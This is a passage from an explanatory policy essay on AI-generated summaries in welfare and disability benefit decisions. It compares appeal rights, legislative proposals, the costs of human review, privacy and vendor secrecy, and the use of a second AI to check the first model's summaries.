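| Notice of AI use | The Home Office gives asylum claimants no details of its AI tools | Canada discloses AI use in some letters; the effect on challenges is unknown |
| Full decision record | Colorado kept no audit trail | Official guidance requires parts of it; the effect on appeals is untested |
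| Agency's burden of proof | Robodebt made people disprove debts | Courts have shifted the burden in cases about Uber and SCHUFA, which didn't involve AI summaries |
| Continued payments | Dutch parents lost their allowance while they waited | Scotland pays people during a challenge; evidence on appeal rates is thin |
| Reviewer who can replace the result | Australian aged care assessors can't | Tribunals already do this; reading the file before an AI summary is untested |
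| Search for similar cases | Robodebt continued after tribunal losses | The DWP reviewed past PIP claims after *MM*; searching stored AI summaries is untested |

### Should a model be involved in this decision at all?

Brennan and colleagues argue that agencies generally shouldn't automate discretion or evaluative judgment, except where this clearly benefits the person affected. A program can check whether someone's name is on a list of citizens, but deciding whether someone is at risk of poverty means weighing circumstances that may not fit any category. UTS (2026) makes the same point about disability support, where there isn't a single right answer.

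Kate Chaney MP's bill would put a similar limit into Australian law. According to a machine-written summary in OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), it would generally bar agencies from automating discretionary judgments, and would introduce a public register and audits by the Ombudsman.

A ban on automated discretion might not have helped Helen, because an official signed her refusal. But the model chose which of the 640 pages mattered, which is a judgment. A ban would have to include AI summaries to cover her case, and it would then also stop agencies from using AI to find a letter that a tired official might miss.

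The second position is to allow AI but give people strong rights. Landau and colleagues roughly agree, but would also have agencies abandon systems that people can't effectively contest. The UK legal charity Public Law Project opposed weakening the right to meaningful human involvement. Abiri adds that people may reject even accurate decisions if they have no credible way to have them reviewed. But most people never appeal, so these rights work best when one person's successful appeal leads to a check of other people's files.

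Others would put more weight on checks before use. A bill by the British peer Lord Clement-Jones, UK Parliament's *Public Authority Algorithmic and Automated Decision-Making Systems Bill [HL]*, would require public bodies to complete impact assessments and meet transparency standards. AUTO-WELF's *Getting people involved in welfare automation*, from a research project covering eight European countries, proposes an algorithm ombudsman in each EU member state and a European register of systems.

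Such checks protect people who would never appeal. But a test that finds important omissions in 2% of a model's summaries can't show which claimants will later be affected.

The case for more automation starts with how badly the present system works. American judges who hear disability appeals have had approval rates from 10% to 90%, according to the National Academy of Social Insurance. The average wait for a first decision rose from 110 days in 2017 to 231 in August 2024. The backlog has since fallen from 1.27 million claims but still stands at 830,000, according to the Washington Examiner's *Social Security cuts backlog for disability claims by 30%, agency says* (2026).

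The law professors Cary Coglianese and David Lehr set out the legal side of this argument in 2017. Abiri notes that they described conditions under which machine learning can be compatible with giving reasons and allowing review. The *Mathews* test gives their argument some support, because the risk of error is one of its factors, and a system that makes fewer errors than officials should do well on it. The Australian government now defends NDIS automation partly on grounds of speed and quality.

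Whether they are right about a tool like Helen's depends on how often officials wrongly refuse people with and without unscreened AI summaries, which nobody has published. Until someone measures this, it seems best to treat approvals and refusals differently. An agency could let a model speed up approvals but require an official to read the recent medical evidence before any refusal. Wrong approvals would cost public money, and the agency could check a random sample of approvals to estimate how much. The agency should still test the tool before launch, and Helen should still have her rights if the official skips a page.

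### Cost, privacy, secrecy and a second AI

The staff time needed for reviews depends mostly on how much people have to read. Suppose the model saves an hour on each of 50,000 renewals, or 50,000 hours in all. The agency refuses 10,000 people, and 2,000 of them ask for a review, which takes six hours each. The reviews take 12,000 hours, so the agency still saves 38,000.

If officials also read the whole file before every refusal, at four hours each, they would spend another 40,000 hours and wipe out the saving. Reading only the past year's specialist letters might take half an hour per refusal, or 5,000 hours in total. Officials would then have found Helen's letter, though they would not catch every omission.

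Storing summaries of medical records creates a privacy risk, but the agency already holds the records themselves. It can link to the originals instead of copying them, restrict who may open the summaries, and delete the summaries once the time for appeals and wider searches has passed. King County (2026), in Washington State, tells staff that AI records about county business are subject to public disclosure rules, but an agency should be able to give Helen her own record without releasing it to anyone who asks.

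Vendor secrecy is a weaker objection here than it was for COMPAS, because Helen mainly needs the summary, the instructions and her own file, none of which reveals the model's weights. Landau and colleagues recommend that government contracts prevent suppliers from using trade secrecy to block a challenge. Contracts should also require suppliers to identify each model version and announce changes. If an expert needs to inspect the model itself, a court can order confidential access, as one did for DNA software.

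A second AI could check the first one's work cheaply. The National Academy of Social Insurance reports that the Social Security Administration already uses a program called Insight to find weaknesses and inconsistencies in draft appeal decisions. A similar check might have warned the official that Helen's summary didn't mention her neurologist.

A second model should be able to send a case to a human reviewer but not to uphold a refusal, because both models may miss the same evidence. If each model misses 5% of important letters and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss the same letter only 0.25% of the time. But if both fail on the same blurred scans, the figure could be close to 5%.
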